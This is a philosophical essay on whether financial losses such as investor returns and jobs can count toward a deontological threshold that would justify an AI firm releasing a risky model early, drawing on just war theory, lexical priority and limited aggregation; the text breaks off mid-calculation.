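# Whether investor losses and forgone commercial gains can count toward a deontological threshold

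## Deontological thresholds and the losses an AI firm faces if it slows down

Deontology is a family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong because of what they are, even when they would do more good than any alternative. Consequentialists, by contrast, think the right act is whichever one has the best results. Deontologists call a moral rule against doing something to people, such as killing or endangering them, a constraint if it holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Threshold (or "moderate") deontologists think one may break a constraint once enough good is at stake. The threshold is the amount of good required.

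Philosophers have mostly discussed thresholds with lives on both sides, as when killing one person would save many. An AI firm can face a different trade-off, because holding back a model may lower the chance of a disaster but costs money. If an early release would break a constraint against endangering people, can the money lost by waiting help to justify the release? The answer depends on how thresholds work and on what counts toward reaching one.

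### Why deontologists accept thresholds

In the standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a hidden nuclear device will kill a great many innocent people unless someone tortures one innocent person. A deontologist who follows the theory strictly forbids the torture even to save a million lives, a conclusion many people find absurd.

There are two serious ways to respond. An absolutist accepts the conclusion, as Immanuel Kant did when he endorsed the saying that one should do justice though the world perish. A threshold deontologist holds that the torture is wrong if it would save two people but permissible if it would save, say, a thousand. Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, describes this second view as the form of deontology that appeals to most people, since it is hard to believe that no disaster, however large, could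 justify breaking a moral rule. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, also calls it a popular alternative to absolutism.

Rawling writes in *Deontology* that, for an absolutist, the reason against killing an innocent person has infinite strength, so nothing can outweigh it. For a threshold deontologist, the reason is very strong but finite. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends thresholds, compares the threshold to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Bad consequences can accumulate without changing what a person may do until they exceed the threshold, just as water can rise behind a dam without affecting the other side until it spills over.

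A constraint may still matter after the threshold is passed. Cook argues that the torture still wrongs its victim even when it is the right thing to do overall, so the torturer may have cause for regret and may owe the victim reparation. A threshold deontologist can therefore think an act is permissible and still think that it does harm and that the agent owes something to those harmed.

### Fixed and sliding thresholds

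Thresholds come in two main forms. Let B be the good that breaking the constraint would secure, and H the harm it would do. Under a fixed threshold, the act is permissible only if

B ≥ K

where K is the same amount for every kind of wrong. Under a sliding threshold, the amount rises with the seriousness of the wrong, which H stands in for here:

B ≥ m × H

The number m is the multiplier: how many times larger than the harm the good must be.

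A fixed threshold is simple but gives odd results. If the threshold is a thousand lives, a person may not torture, or even lie, to save 999 people. Most threshold deontologists therefore prefer a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The philosopher Samantha Brennan, quoted by Cook, observes that it should take much less to justify punching people in the nose than to justify killing them. With a multiplier of 50, killing one person is justified only if it saves at least 50 lives, and killing ten only if it saves at least 500.

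The sliding form's condition, B ≥ m × H, is equivalent to B − m × H ≥ 0, which is the sum a consequentialist would do if they counted every harm they caused m times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that threshold deontology may therefore collapse into a sort of consequentialism. Someone who shares this worry can still use the formula, because the worry is about what kind of theory it belongs to.

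A different objection concerns the constant multiplier. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines a person who would kill ten innocents only if doing so saved at least ten thousand people, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He then imagines an atomic bomb that would kill 10 million innocents but save the whole human race, which then numbered 7 billion. That ratio is only 700 to 1, so a constant multiplier would require the same person to let humanity die. Wonnell concludes that our judgments about the two cases are separate and that no constant multiplier fits both.

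A threshold could also depend on the difference between the lives saved and the lives lost, rather than their ratio. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, know of no threshold theory that explicitly chooses between the two, so they asked ordinary people about a man who can stop a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills bystanders. Participants were confident that he should not kill 99 to save 100, but were about evenly split on killing one to save two, although the difference is a single life in both cases. When the experimenters kept the ratio at one to two and raised the numbers to 10 against 20 and 100 against 200, the average answer hardly changed. People therefore seem to track the ratio, but this is a finding about moral psychology, and the correct theory might be different.

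### How much good, and what kinds of good

There is no agreed value for K or m. Thomas Nagel once suggested that preventing an evil such as the deaths of fifty innocent people might justify killing one, which Cook reads as a ratio of about 50 to 1. Other writers use a thousand as an illustration. In experiments by Nelkin and colleagues, participants were evenly divided at two to one, far below the ratios philosophers usually have in mind.

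Ellis imagines terrorists who threaten to kill some hostages unless a person commits one murder. In Act 1 the murder saves one hostage, in Act 2 it saves two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a planeload. The threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the murder must become right somewhere in between. Ellis thinks there is no good reason to put that point at one number of hostages rather than the number before it. On a deontological view, the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its consequences, so there is no common measure for weighing it against them. Cook replies that people's shared moral intuitions can locate the threshold. Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, objects that if a rescue is one life short of the threshold, a would-be rescuer could make the killing permissible by pulling one more person into danger.

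The discussion so far concerns how much good is needed to meet a threshold. The question of which kinds of good count toward B has had much less attention, partly because the standard examples have lives on both sides and so don't raise it. Hurd's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) starts from Alexander's complaint that thresholds are arbitrary additions to deontology, which is also mostly a complaint about where they fall.

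A few writers have commented on this neglected question. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) says that on Moore's position a constraint gives way especially when this averts horrors "as opposed to merely making people quite well off". In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) notes that some deontologists would let a good outweigh the wrong of harming someone if it were vastly greater, or if it were of a different and more important kind. Huemer is unusual in treating these as separate justifications. After arriving at the 50 to 1 ratio, Cook says in a footnote that applying it to other kinds of consequence would get very complicated, and leaves the matter to the reader. The nearest thing to a full treatment is *Law, Economics, and Morality*, in which the legal scholars Zamir and Medina propose writing thresholds as mathematical functions that lawyers and economists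 can use. By Wonnell's account, they also rank lives above sums of money.

A comparison that Ellis draws for another purpose shows why the kind of loss matters. People know how to assess the justification of someone who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital, because the limit exists to protect life and limb and the driver is trying to save a life. If the driver were speeding to close a business deal, it would be much less clear how to weigh the deal against the danger, or whether the deal should count at all. Similarly, people can agree on how high the threshold is, which is the height of the wall in Moore's dam, and still disagree about which losses count toward it.

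If money counts toward the threshold, Alexander's puzzle has a financial version. A firm slightly short of the threshold could reach it by raising more capital, because it would then have more to lose by waiting.

### What a slowdown costs

When a firm delays a model, different people bear different kinds of loss. Investors may lose money they have already put in, for instance if the firm borrowed to build data centres and cannot repay its lenders without income from the new model. They also miss out on future profits, which nobody holds yet. A fall in the share price usually combines both kinds of loss, because the price investors paid already included expected future earnings. People disagree about whether missing out on a profit is a harm at all.

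Workers lose jobs and wages that they already have or would have had if the firm had grown. Finally, users and the public go without whatever the model would have done for them. That might be a cheaper service or a slightly better search tool, but it might also be a medical discovery that saves lives. For this reason, the example that follows leaves out benefits to users and the public and covers only the money and the jobs.

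In a hypothetical case, whose numbers are not estimates for any real firm, a company has finished a new AI model. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 1 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. Those people have not agreed to the risk. Suppose for simplicity that another year of work would remove the danger. Waiting would cost 100 million shareholders and pension savers $2,000 each, or $200 billion in total, and 20,000 people would lose their jobs.

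Expected deaths are an odd quantity here because either nobody dies or a million people do, so no outcome has exactly 1,000 deaths. Nelkin and colleagues also weight deaths by their probability, though, in what they call the expected ratio, which is the number of people saved times the chance of saving them, divided by the number killed times the chance of killing them. Their participants gave nearly the same answers about a plan with a 1% chance of killing 100 bystanders as about a plan certain to kill one, when either would save five people. They preferred to spread the risk only when they compared plans side by side. The chance of saving people mattered more than the chance of killing them. Participants were broadly willing to sacrifice four people to save five for certain, but not for a 1% chance of saving 500. The invented example avoids that complication by making the losses from waiting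 certain, but real firms cannot be so sure of their losses.

It also assumes that the release would break a constraint, which it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how deontologists should handle uncertain harms as a recent and unsettled question. Versions of deontology that focus on intention forbid aiming at a death, as an end or as a means, and the firm does neither. Other deontologists focus on causing a death, and the firm might say that it only enabled one if the disaster came about through somebody else's misuse of the model. Nelkin and colleagues, however, suggest that imposing a significant risk on people may be wrong in itself, much as killing them is. Many people would consider a 1 in 1,000 risk significant when a million lives depend on it. The assumption is for the sake of argument, because anyone who denies the constraint doesn't need a threshold and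 can weigh the 1,000 expected deaths directly against the losses.

Given this assumption, we can fill in only one side of the sliding formula. H is 1,000 expected deaths, so B has to be worth at least 50,000 lives if m is 50, and at least 2,000 even if m is only 2. But B consists of $200 billion and 20,000 jobs, and the formula doesn't determine how many lives these are worth, if any.

### Four views of what counts

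Some philosophers and lawyers hold that money and lives are different kinds of value, so no amount of lost returns can make up for deaths. Keating takes a similar position in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, where he gives avoiding serious harm priority over providing benefits. Defenders of limited aggregation hold that losses to different people may be added together only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest loss on the other side, so the $2,000 that each saver loses matters more than the $200 billion total. Many economists count every loss, however small, and compare deaths with dollars by putting a price on each expected death averted. On the remaining view, financial losses count only through the deaths and hardship they cause, so they enter B as the illness, poverty or early death that follows when people lose their savings or work.

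## The view that money and lives are different kinds of value

The classic statement of this view comes from Kant, who wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that everything "has either a price or a dignity". Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought that persons have dignity because they can reason about what they ought to do and bind themselves to a moral law, while the things that satisfy people's wants have a market price. If a fire destroys a warehouse and kills the night watchman, an insurer can pay for another warehouse just as good. The insurer can also pay the watchman's family, but the money doesn't replace him, and a larger payment would come no closer to doing so.

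On this view, money matters because of what people can do with it, so its value depends on the people it serves. A firm that accepted deaths in return for profits would be treating the people who died as things with a price. Larger profits wouldn't bring the firm closer to a threshold, because its mistake was to make that kind of exchange at all. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017) observe in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the idea of a fundamental difference in value between persons and things has strong intuitive appeal, and that Kantian ethics is unusual in building a whole moral system around it.

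A threshold deontologist can't accept all of this. If a person has no equivalent, then fifty other people aren't equivalent to her either, and Kant would not have allowed anyone to kill her to save them. A threshold deontologist would allow it, and so needs the weaker claim that enough lives can outweigh a life but no amount of money can. Philosophers say that one value has lexical priority over another if no amount of the lower makes up for any loss of the higher. The term comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b".

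The term "lexical priority" comes from John Rawls, who used it for ranking principles of justice. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) discusses the most debated version, that no number of mild headaches could justify taking an innocent life. Judith Jarvis Thomson called that obviously true, though Alastair Norcross has argued against it. Someone who accepts it could still reject the same claim about money, since losing a pension is much worse than having a headache. Excluding money takes a separate argument, and the best known one comes from the ethics of war.

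### Wars that end recessions

Just war theory is the traditional account of when and how a country may fight. One of its rules, the proportionality condition, forbids a war whose destructiveness is excessive compared with the relevant good it does. The rule covers civilian deaths that are a side effect of attacking something else. That makes it a closer parallel to the AI firm than the torture example is, because the firm doesn't aim at anybody's death either.

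Writers disagree about which goods count toward a war's proportionality. James Turner Johnson, a historian of just war theory, counts every good and every evil that a war produces. So does the philosopher Douglas Lackey, who would call a war disproportionate only if it did a great deal more harm than good. Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, thinks both are wrong to count everything. He imagines a country that has a just cause for war and is also in a recession, which the war would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. The recovery would be a real benefit, but Hurka says it can't make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate: "Killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods". He also denies that a war can become permissible because it speeds up the development of nuclear power or pleases soldiers who are tired of training and want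 to fight.

Hurka proposes that only goods contained in the just cause are relevant, meaning the aim that permits the war, such as repelling an invasion or stopping a genocide. In a war to free an occupied country, the country's freedom counts, but new jobs in munitions factories do not. The restriction can also work in a war's favour. The money the United States spent on the Gulf War of 1991 might have done more good as development aid to Africa, but Hurka says this doesn't make the war disproportionate, because aid was not part of its cause.

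In a later paper, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka says that harm to the world's economy counts fully against a war, but a boost to the economy counts nothing in its favour. Under the same rule, the ruin that an AI firm's release brought on other businesses would be a reason against releasing, but the firm's own new income would not be a reason for it. Much then depends on whether the cost of waiting is a harm or only a missed gain.

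Hurka's argument rests on a judgment about one case, and that judgment has another explanation. A government can end a recession by building roads, so killing people to end one is unnecessary, and that alone would make it wrong. To test Hurka's claim, we have to suppose that only the war would end the recession. I suspect most people would still refuse to count the recovery if the recession were mild, and would be less sure if it were severe. But in the severe case they may be thinking of the people whom severe recessions impoverish or kill, and Hurka excludes those people with the word "merely". His case is good evidence that economic gains as such don't justify killing, but it leaves open what to say about deaths that have economic causes.

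### Economic gains as added weight

A softer version of the view relies on a distinction between sufficient and contributing just causes, which Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim drew in an article on the Gulf War. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify war by itself. A contributing cause can't, but it adds weight once a sufficient cause exists. Hurka, who draws on their article, gives the example of the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. He thinks most people would say that a war fought only to end it would have been wrong, but that once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, ending the repression counted in the war's favour and helped make it proportionate. Criminal punishment works in a similar way. The state may not imprison a man merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but after he has committed one, a judge may consider how dangerous he is when sentencing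 him.

Perhaps profits can't justify endangering people by themselves but can add weight when lives are at stake too. Suppose releasing the model now would also save 40,000 lives. With 1,000 expected deaths and a multiplier of 50, the release would have to save 50,000 lives to be justified, so it is 10,000 short. If the $200 billion could make up the difference, each missing life would in effect be priced at $20 million. Anyone who excludes money because lives have no price can't accept that. This softer version of the view is therefore inconsistent with the original argument whenever money changes the verdict.

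Hurka doesn't go this far. He allows only some economic contributing causes, such as preventing a recession that an aggressor would bring about by seizing oil fields. In a later paper, he tentatively suggests that an economic good may count when it results from achieving the just cause, but not when it results only from the means. He illustrates this with peace between Israel and the Palestinians. The coalition that the United States assembled for the Gulf War brought Arab states and Israel into contact, which helped lead to the Oslo Accords, but that benefit doesn't count because it came from the means of fighting. If the 2003 Iraq War had led to a settlement by ending Iraq's payments to the families of suicide bombers, the settlement would have counted, because ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim of war.

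Suppose the firm's model would save lives by finding a new drug. The wages patients earn after they recover result from saving them, so they might count by Hurka's test. The firm's income from selling access to the model doesn't count, because it results from the means of saving them, as the wartime boost to industry results from the means of fighting the war.

McMahan once had a more general argument for excluding such goods. If only certain kinds of good can justify a war, he reasoned, it makes no sense to let other kinds help to justify it. Hurka and the philosopher Frances Kamm call this the No Sense Argument. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan says that it was badly mistaken, partly because it fails to distinguish two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to it, roughly because they are responsible for the wrong that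 the war would prevent. Only preventing that wrong can justify harming them on the ground that they are liable. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who aren't liable, such as bystanders, which can be justified only as the lesser evil. McMahan sees no reason why goods outside the just cause should never count toward wide proportionality.

McMahan's examples suggest that his change of mind doesn't help the AI firm, even though the people the firm endangers are bystanders in this sense. In one example, America's entry into the Second World War leaves some Americans poorer and others very much richer, and he thinks the financial gains could outweigh the financial losses. In the examples where someone dies, saving a larger number of lives offsets the deaths. He also agrees with Hurka and Kamm that some good effects don't weigh at all against certain types of harm. He thinks that which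 effects count, and how much, is mainly a question of justice in distributing benefits and harms among people who neither deserve the benefits nor are liable to the harms. So he rejects a shortcut to Hurka's conclusion without saying that money can justify killing. Anyone who wants to exclude money now has to appeal to what money is, or to who gets it and who dies.

Kamm and McMahan also disagree about bundling different goods to justify a harm, which matters to a firm that expects both to save lives and to make money. In Kamm's example, an army can achieve its just cause only by killing slightly more civilians than the cause justifies, but the same attack would also save a much larger number of other civilians. She tentatively thinks that the attack is permissible. But if the army could achieve its cause without exceeding the number of deaths the cause justifies, she thinks it would be wrong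 to kill extra civilians for the further good. McMahan replies that this is sometimes permissible, provided that the further good would justify the extra deaths by itself.

Suppose that the firm could save the 40,000 lives by releasing its model only to hospitals, which would cause 200 expected deaths, and that releasing it to everyone would add 800 expected deaths and nearly all of the profit. On Kamm's view, the firm may not add the 800 deaths. On McMahan's, it needs a separate justification for them, and only money is left to provide one. On either view, the lives that a limited release would save can't help justify the danger of a wider one.

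### Lives and money in a threshold formula

Zamir and Medina build lexical priority for lives over money into their mathematical thresholds when they discuss which costs and benefits are relevant. They can't exclude money from every threshold, because they also apply their method to contract law, where the stakes of breaking a promise are usually financial. Which kinds of value count would then depend on what the constraint protects. Money might justify breaking a promise to deliver goods, but not killing someone.

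The sliding formula needs only a small change to fit this. Let L be the number of lives that breaking the constraint would save, and D the number of deaths it would be expected to cause. The act is permissible only if

L ≥ m × D

and money enters only when two permissible acts do equally well on lives. In the original example L is 0 and D is 1,000, so with m at 50 the condition requires 0 to be at least 50,000. No amount of money changes either side.

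Besides objecting to a constant multiplier, Wonnell has other doubts about formulas like this. Adding lives and money requires a common unit, and he finds the one he considers, total happiness, unattractive in some ways. A lexical ranking needs no common unit because it never adds the two. He also asks whether a mathematical function is the right way to think about constraints at all, since people who follow a rule against killing don't usually experience it as the result of a calculation.

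Wonnell's third doubt is about abuse. Someone has to decide which acts break a constraint and how much good overrides it, and Wonnell thinks these decisions leave officials enough freedom to justify what they already wanted to do. A firm would have the same freedom and a financial interest in the answer. This seems to me a practical reason for keeping money out of the formula, since a company can easily produce a large forecast of lost revenue that outsiders can't easily check. But the reason isn't decisive, because a firm that couldn't count its profits would have an incentive to exaggerate the number of lives its product would save.

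### Small risks of death

The main objection to ranking lives above money concerns risk. Smith sets out the problem by giving each outcome two scores. Adapting his headache example, let each death score −1 on the first scale and each dollar lost −1 on the second. We compare acts by their expected scores, and look at the second scale only if they tie on the first. The choice in the example is then between

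release now: (−1,000, 0)
wait a year: (0, −200 billion)

Waiting is better on the first scale, so the firm must wait. If the chance of disaster falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a trillion, the expected deaths from release fall to one millionth of a death, but waiting is still better on the first scale, whatever it costs.

The same reasoning would forbid ordinary activities. In Smith's example, a friend feels a headache coming on, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Nobody would be allowed to make the drive, no matter how bad the headache was or how many friends had one. Nobody would be allowed to put up an office building either, because a crane might drop something on a passer-by. Almost every act carries some chance of killing somebody, so two acts would rarely tie exactly on the first scale, and money would rarely affect a decision.

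Treating a death as infinitely bad on a single scale would be even worse. Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die of a disease without treatment. Any of three medicines would cure the disease, but each might cause a fatal reaction. The chance is 20% for the first medicine, 1% for the second and tiny for the third. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is also infinitely bad, so all three medicines come out equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them. The two scales avoid this, since the third medicine scores best on the first scale, but they don't solve the problem of the drive.

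Huemer argues in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* that a lexical view can treat risk in only three ways, all of them bad. If it forbids any risk at all, nobody may do anything, since even going near another person carries some chance of passing on a deadly disease. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The third option is to set a cut-off, forbidding risks above it whatever the benefit and allowing risks below it to be weighed in the ordinary way.

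Huemer adds that his argument doesn't affect threshold deontologists, who can say that a sufficiently large expected benefit justifies the risk of violating a right. But when the only benefit is financial, the argument still applies to someone who accepts thresholds and refuses to count money, because she thinks that no amount is sufficient.

Most defenders of lexical views choose the cut-off. Bjorndahl and colleagues propose a notion of "morally insignificant risk", which would let a Kantian accept some material benefits that carry some risk to persons. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) also argues that lexical priorities can guide risky choices. He ignores outcomes whose probability is too low, and lets the cut-off vary with the stakes and with the time and resources available for deciding. If the cut-off is 1 in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy is permitted.

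This is roughly how most people live, but Smith shows that the cut-off gives different answers depending on how the same risk is described. Suppose ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned, and the rest are painkillers that look the same. If you hand your friend a pill, the chance of killing him is 1 in a million, which is above the cut-off, so you may not do it. But you could also treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a chance of 1 in 10 million. Each chance is then below the cut-off, so you may ignore them all and hand over a pill.

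It isn't obvious how to divide up outcomes. Smith considers treating equally bad outcomes as one, which groups the ten deaths together and forbids handing over a pill. Then he supposes that the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three, and so on. These outcomes aren't equally bad, so they count separately. Each then falls below the cut-off, and it becomes permissible to hand over a pill even though more lives are at risk. If we divide outcomes as finely as possible, the painkillers become separate outcomes too, and we ignore everything that could happen. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring only outcomes that are improbable compared with the most likely one, but Smith proves that a finer division can still change the verdict.

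An AI firm could exploit this without being dishonest. Its release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, but there may be 10,000 ways the disaster could happen, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. A careful safety team that listed them separately would find each one below the cut-off, and a more detailed list would make the release look safer.

Smith's own solution is to measure risk in a second way when deciding what to ignore. What matters is how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. He calls this normic risk. A fatal crash on a short drive in a sound car with a sober driver would need explaining, perhaps by a failed brake or a pedestrian who ran into the road. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation. Probabilities shrink when we divide an outcome, because the probabilities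 of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. Abnormality follows a different rule:

abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y

An outcome is therefore exactly as abnormal as its least abnormal part, so dividing it can't make every part more abnormal than the whole. After setting aside the sufficiently abnormal outcomes, we weigh the rest by their probabilities, as before.

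This solves the problem of division but creates another. If a fatal crash on one drive is abnormal enough to ignore, the same rule lets us ignore a fatal crash somewhere among a hundred million drives, though we know one will almost certainly happen. For the AI firm, the result of the test depends on the source of the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the engineers know of a fault that some user may trigger by chance, a disaster would need no special explanation, and the firm must take it into account. If they know of no fault and based the estimate on general uncertainty about new technology, a disaster would need explaining. The firm might then be free to ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, which I find hard to accept.

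In *Absolutist AI*, which proposes building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, Barrington (2023) criticises the plain cut-off for a different reason. The cut-off ignores any probability that is small enough, whether one person would die or a billion. Barrington instead leaves the probabilities as they are and rounds the expected violation of the duty to the nearest unit. If the unit is one death, a drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, while the same chance of killing a billion people still counts as 100 expected deaths. When two acts round to the same number, their overall expected value decides between them, and money can count toward that.

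Rounding also faces a version of the problem of division, because an agent can divide an act as well as an outcome. In Huemer's example, a court that convicts only people who are at least 95% likely to be guilty convicts two defendants, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Each conviction is acceptable, but the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.84%, which would be too high for a single conviction. Similarly, an AI firm might release a new version of its model every week, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a million people. That is 0.1 expected deaths a week, which rounds to zero, but 5.2 over a year. Barrington suggests keeping track of the risk an agent has already taken and rounding less generously as it grows. That seems right for one firm, but it is less clear what to do when fifty firms each release one version.

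### The verdict on the example

On this view the firm must wait. There are 1,000 expected deaths on one side and no lives on the other, so the $200 billion doesn't count, and neither would $200 trillion. The 20,000 jobs don't count either, because Hurka wouldn't count ending a recession, and lost jobs are a large part of what makes a recession bad.

The reply about small risks doesn't justify the release. A 1 in 1,000 chance is 5,000 times higher than a cut-off of 1 in 5 million, and 1,000 expected deaths don't round to zero unless the rounding unit is more than 2,000 deaths. The result of Smith's test is less certain, but the engineers presumably know what is wrong with the model, since another year of work would remove the danger.

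The view is harder to defend when the danger is much smaller. If we round to the nearest whole death, a disaster that would kill a million people stops counting as a violation once its chance falls below 1 in 2 million. Just above that point, $200 billion can't justify the release, but just below it the firm may weigh the money against about half an expected death. That requires putting a price on a life after all, and at almost any price the firm may go ahead. Rounding to a different unit would move this jump but wouldn't remove it. Someone who holds the view has to accept such a jump somewhere or else forbid the drive to the pharmacy.

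## The view that only losses serious for each person count

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man named Jones. His hand is crushed and he is getting very painful shocks. The station can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) half-jokingly doubts that most people would agree.

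Fewer people would hesitate over a version by Keating, which Simons (2007) adapts in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*. In it, the technician will die unless the station interrupts the broadcast, which a billion people are watching, for thirty minutes. Keating holds that no amount of inconvenience, spread over many people, adds up to the loss of a life.

Limited aggregation explains the judgment about Jones. It adds up only losses that are serious enough compared with the gravest loss on the other side, and its defenders call these losses "relevant". Missing fifteen minutes of football isn't relevant to Jones's agony, so the number of viewers doesn't affect the decision. Ranking lives above money doesn't explain the judgment, because Jones's life isn't in danger and the viewers aren't losing money. Both sides face unpleasant experiences, and his is far worse than any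 viewer's.

### Sore throats, paraplegia and $2,000

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, describe a case of Frances Kamm's in which a rescuer can save either Albert's life, or Betty's life and also cure Collin's sore throat. If Collin were well, the rescuer would be permitted to save either Albert or Betty. Kamm thinks the sore throat makes no difference, because it would be unfair for Albert to lose all chance of rescue because of it.

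This separates Kamm's view from the ranking of lives above money, which lets money decide between two acts that do equally well on lives. Suppose the AI firm had to choose between two releases that were equally dangerous, but to different people. The ranking would let it pick the more profitable one. Her reasoning suggests that if the extra profit meant only a little more for each investor, it shouldn't deprive either group of its chance of being spared.

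Kamm also argues against adding sore throats together, on the ground that anyone who is otherwise well has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save another person's life. In the reconstruction in Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, each person with a sore throat would have to agree, when she compares herself with the dying person, that his need comes first. Since each of them would have to agree, there is no disagreement for their numbers to settle, even if there are a million of them.

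Voorhoeve turned this idea into a general rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims, which he first defended in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Under this rule, we compare each loss with the gravest loss on the other side and discard it if it is too small by comparison. We then add up the remaining losses on each side and prevent the larger total. A loss counts for more the larger it is and the worse off the person would be without help.

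The rule needs a test for which losses are too small to count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks us to imagine being the person with the smaller loss, caring about ourselves as much as morality allows and about strangers as little as it allows. If we could then permissibly prevent our own loss rather than the stranger's, our loss is relevant. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his only medicine on himself, even if a stranger will die without it, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So a large enough number of paraplegias can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Kamm is stricter in places, and has written that even 10,000 people facing paraplegia can't outweigh one facing death. Voorhoeve finds that absurd as advice to a national health service.

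Many people share this pair of judgments. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and 4% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably isn't typical even of philosophers, since people interested in the topic were more likely to answer.

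His other piece of evidence is a public outcry in Oregon. In 1990, state officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness, and put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks compassion for the dying explains the outrage better than any rule about relevance does. Voorhoeve replies that the rule is partly based on compassion, because applying it means imagining oneself in each person's position.

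A saver in the AI firm example would lose $2,000. If she could save a drowning stranger only by ruining a $2,000 watch, most people would say that she must. By that standard her loss is irrelevant when compared with a death, and since the rule never adds irrelevant losses together, the $200 billion total doesn't matter. Her loss is less clearly irrelevant than a headache, though, because many people could give $2,000 to a charity that might save a life and don't think it wrong to keep the money.

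The test is how serious a loss is for the person who bears it, so some financial losses pass. A woman who would lose her home and all her savings might be allowed to protect them rather than save a stranger. Suppose the same $200 billion loss fell on 200,000 people, who would each lose $1 million and be left destitute. Someone who ranks lives above money would still ignore these losses. Under limited aggregation they might count, and if they did, the firm could appeal to them.

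### Overriding a right with many small benefits

Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help, but the AI firm would be endangering people. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that even someone who thinks we should cure a great many headaches rather than save one life can deny that we may kill one person to cure them. To use the rule with a sliding threshold, we have to apply it first, so that B includes only relevant losses, and then ask whether B ≥ m × H.

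In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) asks whether many small benefits can justify infringing a right. She thinks that the good required rises with the harm to the victim, as does Samantha Brennan, who said it should take much less to justify a punch in the nose than a killing. Suppose that kicking a man would hurt him a little and do a great deal of good. Thomson thinks the kick is permissible if the good consists in saving someone's life, but not if it is the sum of tiny satisfactions for a large number of people.

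She proposes a strict rule to explain this, the High-Threshold Thesis. Nobody may infringe a right unless at least one person would gain so much that that person's gain alone would justify it. Gains to different people cannot be added together. Since nobody may kill one person to save one other, it follows that nobody may kill one to save a billion.

Thomson accepts this result. She suspects that people feel uneasy about it when the numbers are large because they think the one person ought to volunteer. Even if he ought to, no one would be entitled to kill him, just as no one is entitled to take blood by force from people who ought to give it.

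A threshold deontologist can't accept the thesis for killing, because she thinks that enough lives justify it. The thesis would also be too strong for the AI firm example, because it would exclude the investors' money, the jobs and any number of lives that an early release might save. Thomson knows that many readers will reject the thesis, and she rests none of her later arguments on it. But she insists that anyone who rejects it needs some other limit on adding up gains, because she thinks no moral view could allow killing one person to spare billions a slight headache. Limited aggregation is one such limit, and it lets a threshold deontologist count lives and paraplegias toward B but not headaches.

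### Judging before or after the event

Voorhoeve sets out his rule using only choices whose results are certain, but the AI firm doesn't know whether anyone will die, or who. To apply the rule here, we have to decide what a person at risk stands to lose, which can be described in two ways.

We could judge after the event, by the harm that people would in fact suffer. A loss of $2,000 is too small to be relevant to a death in the disaster, so the investors' losses don't count and only the 20,000 lost jobs might. It isn't clear that losing a job is relevant to a death, but it makes no difference when m is 50. B would have to be worth 50,000 lives, and 20,000 lost jobs wouldn't be enough even if each were as bad as a death, so the firm must wait.

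We could also judge before the event, by the risk that each person runs. If the danger is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each has a 1,000 in 8 billion chance of being killed, or 1 in 8 million. Suppose we price one expected death at $10 million, a round figure of the kind governments use. The risk to each person is then worth

$10,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $1.25

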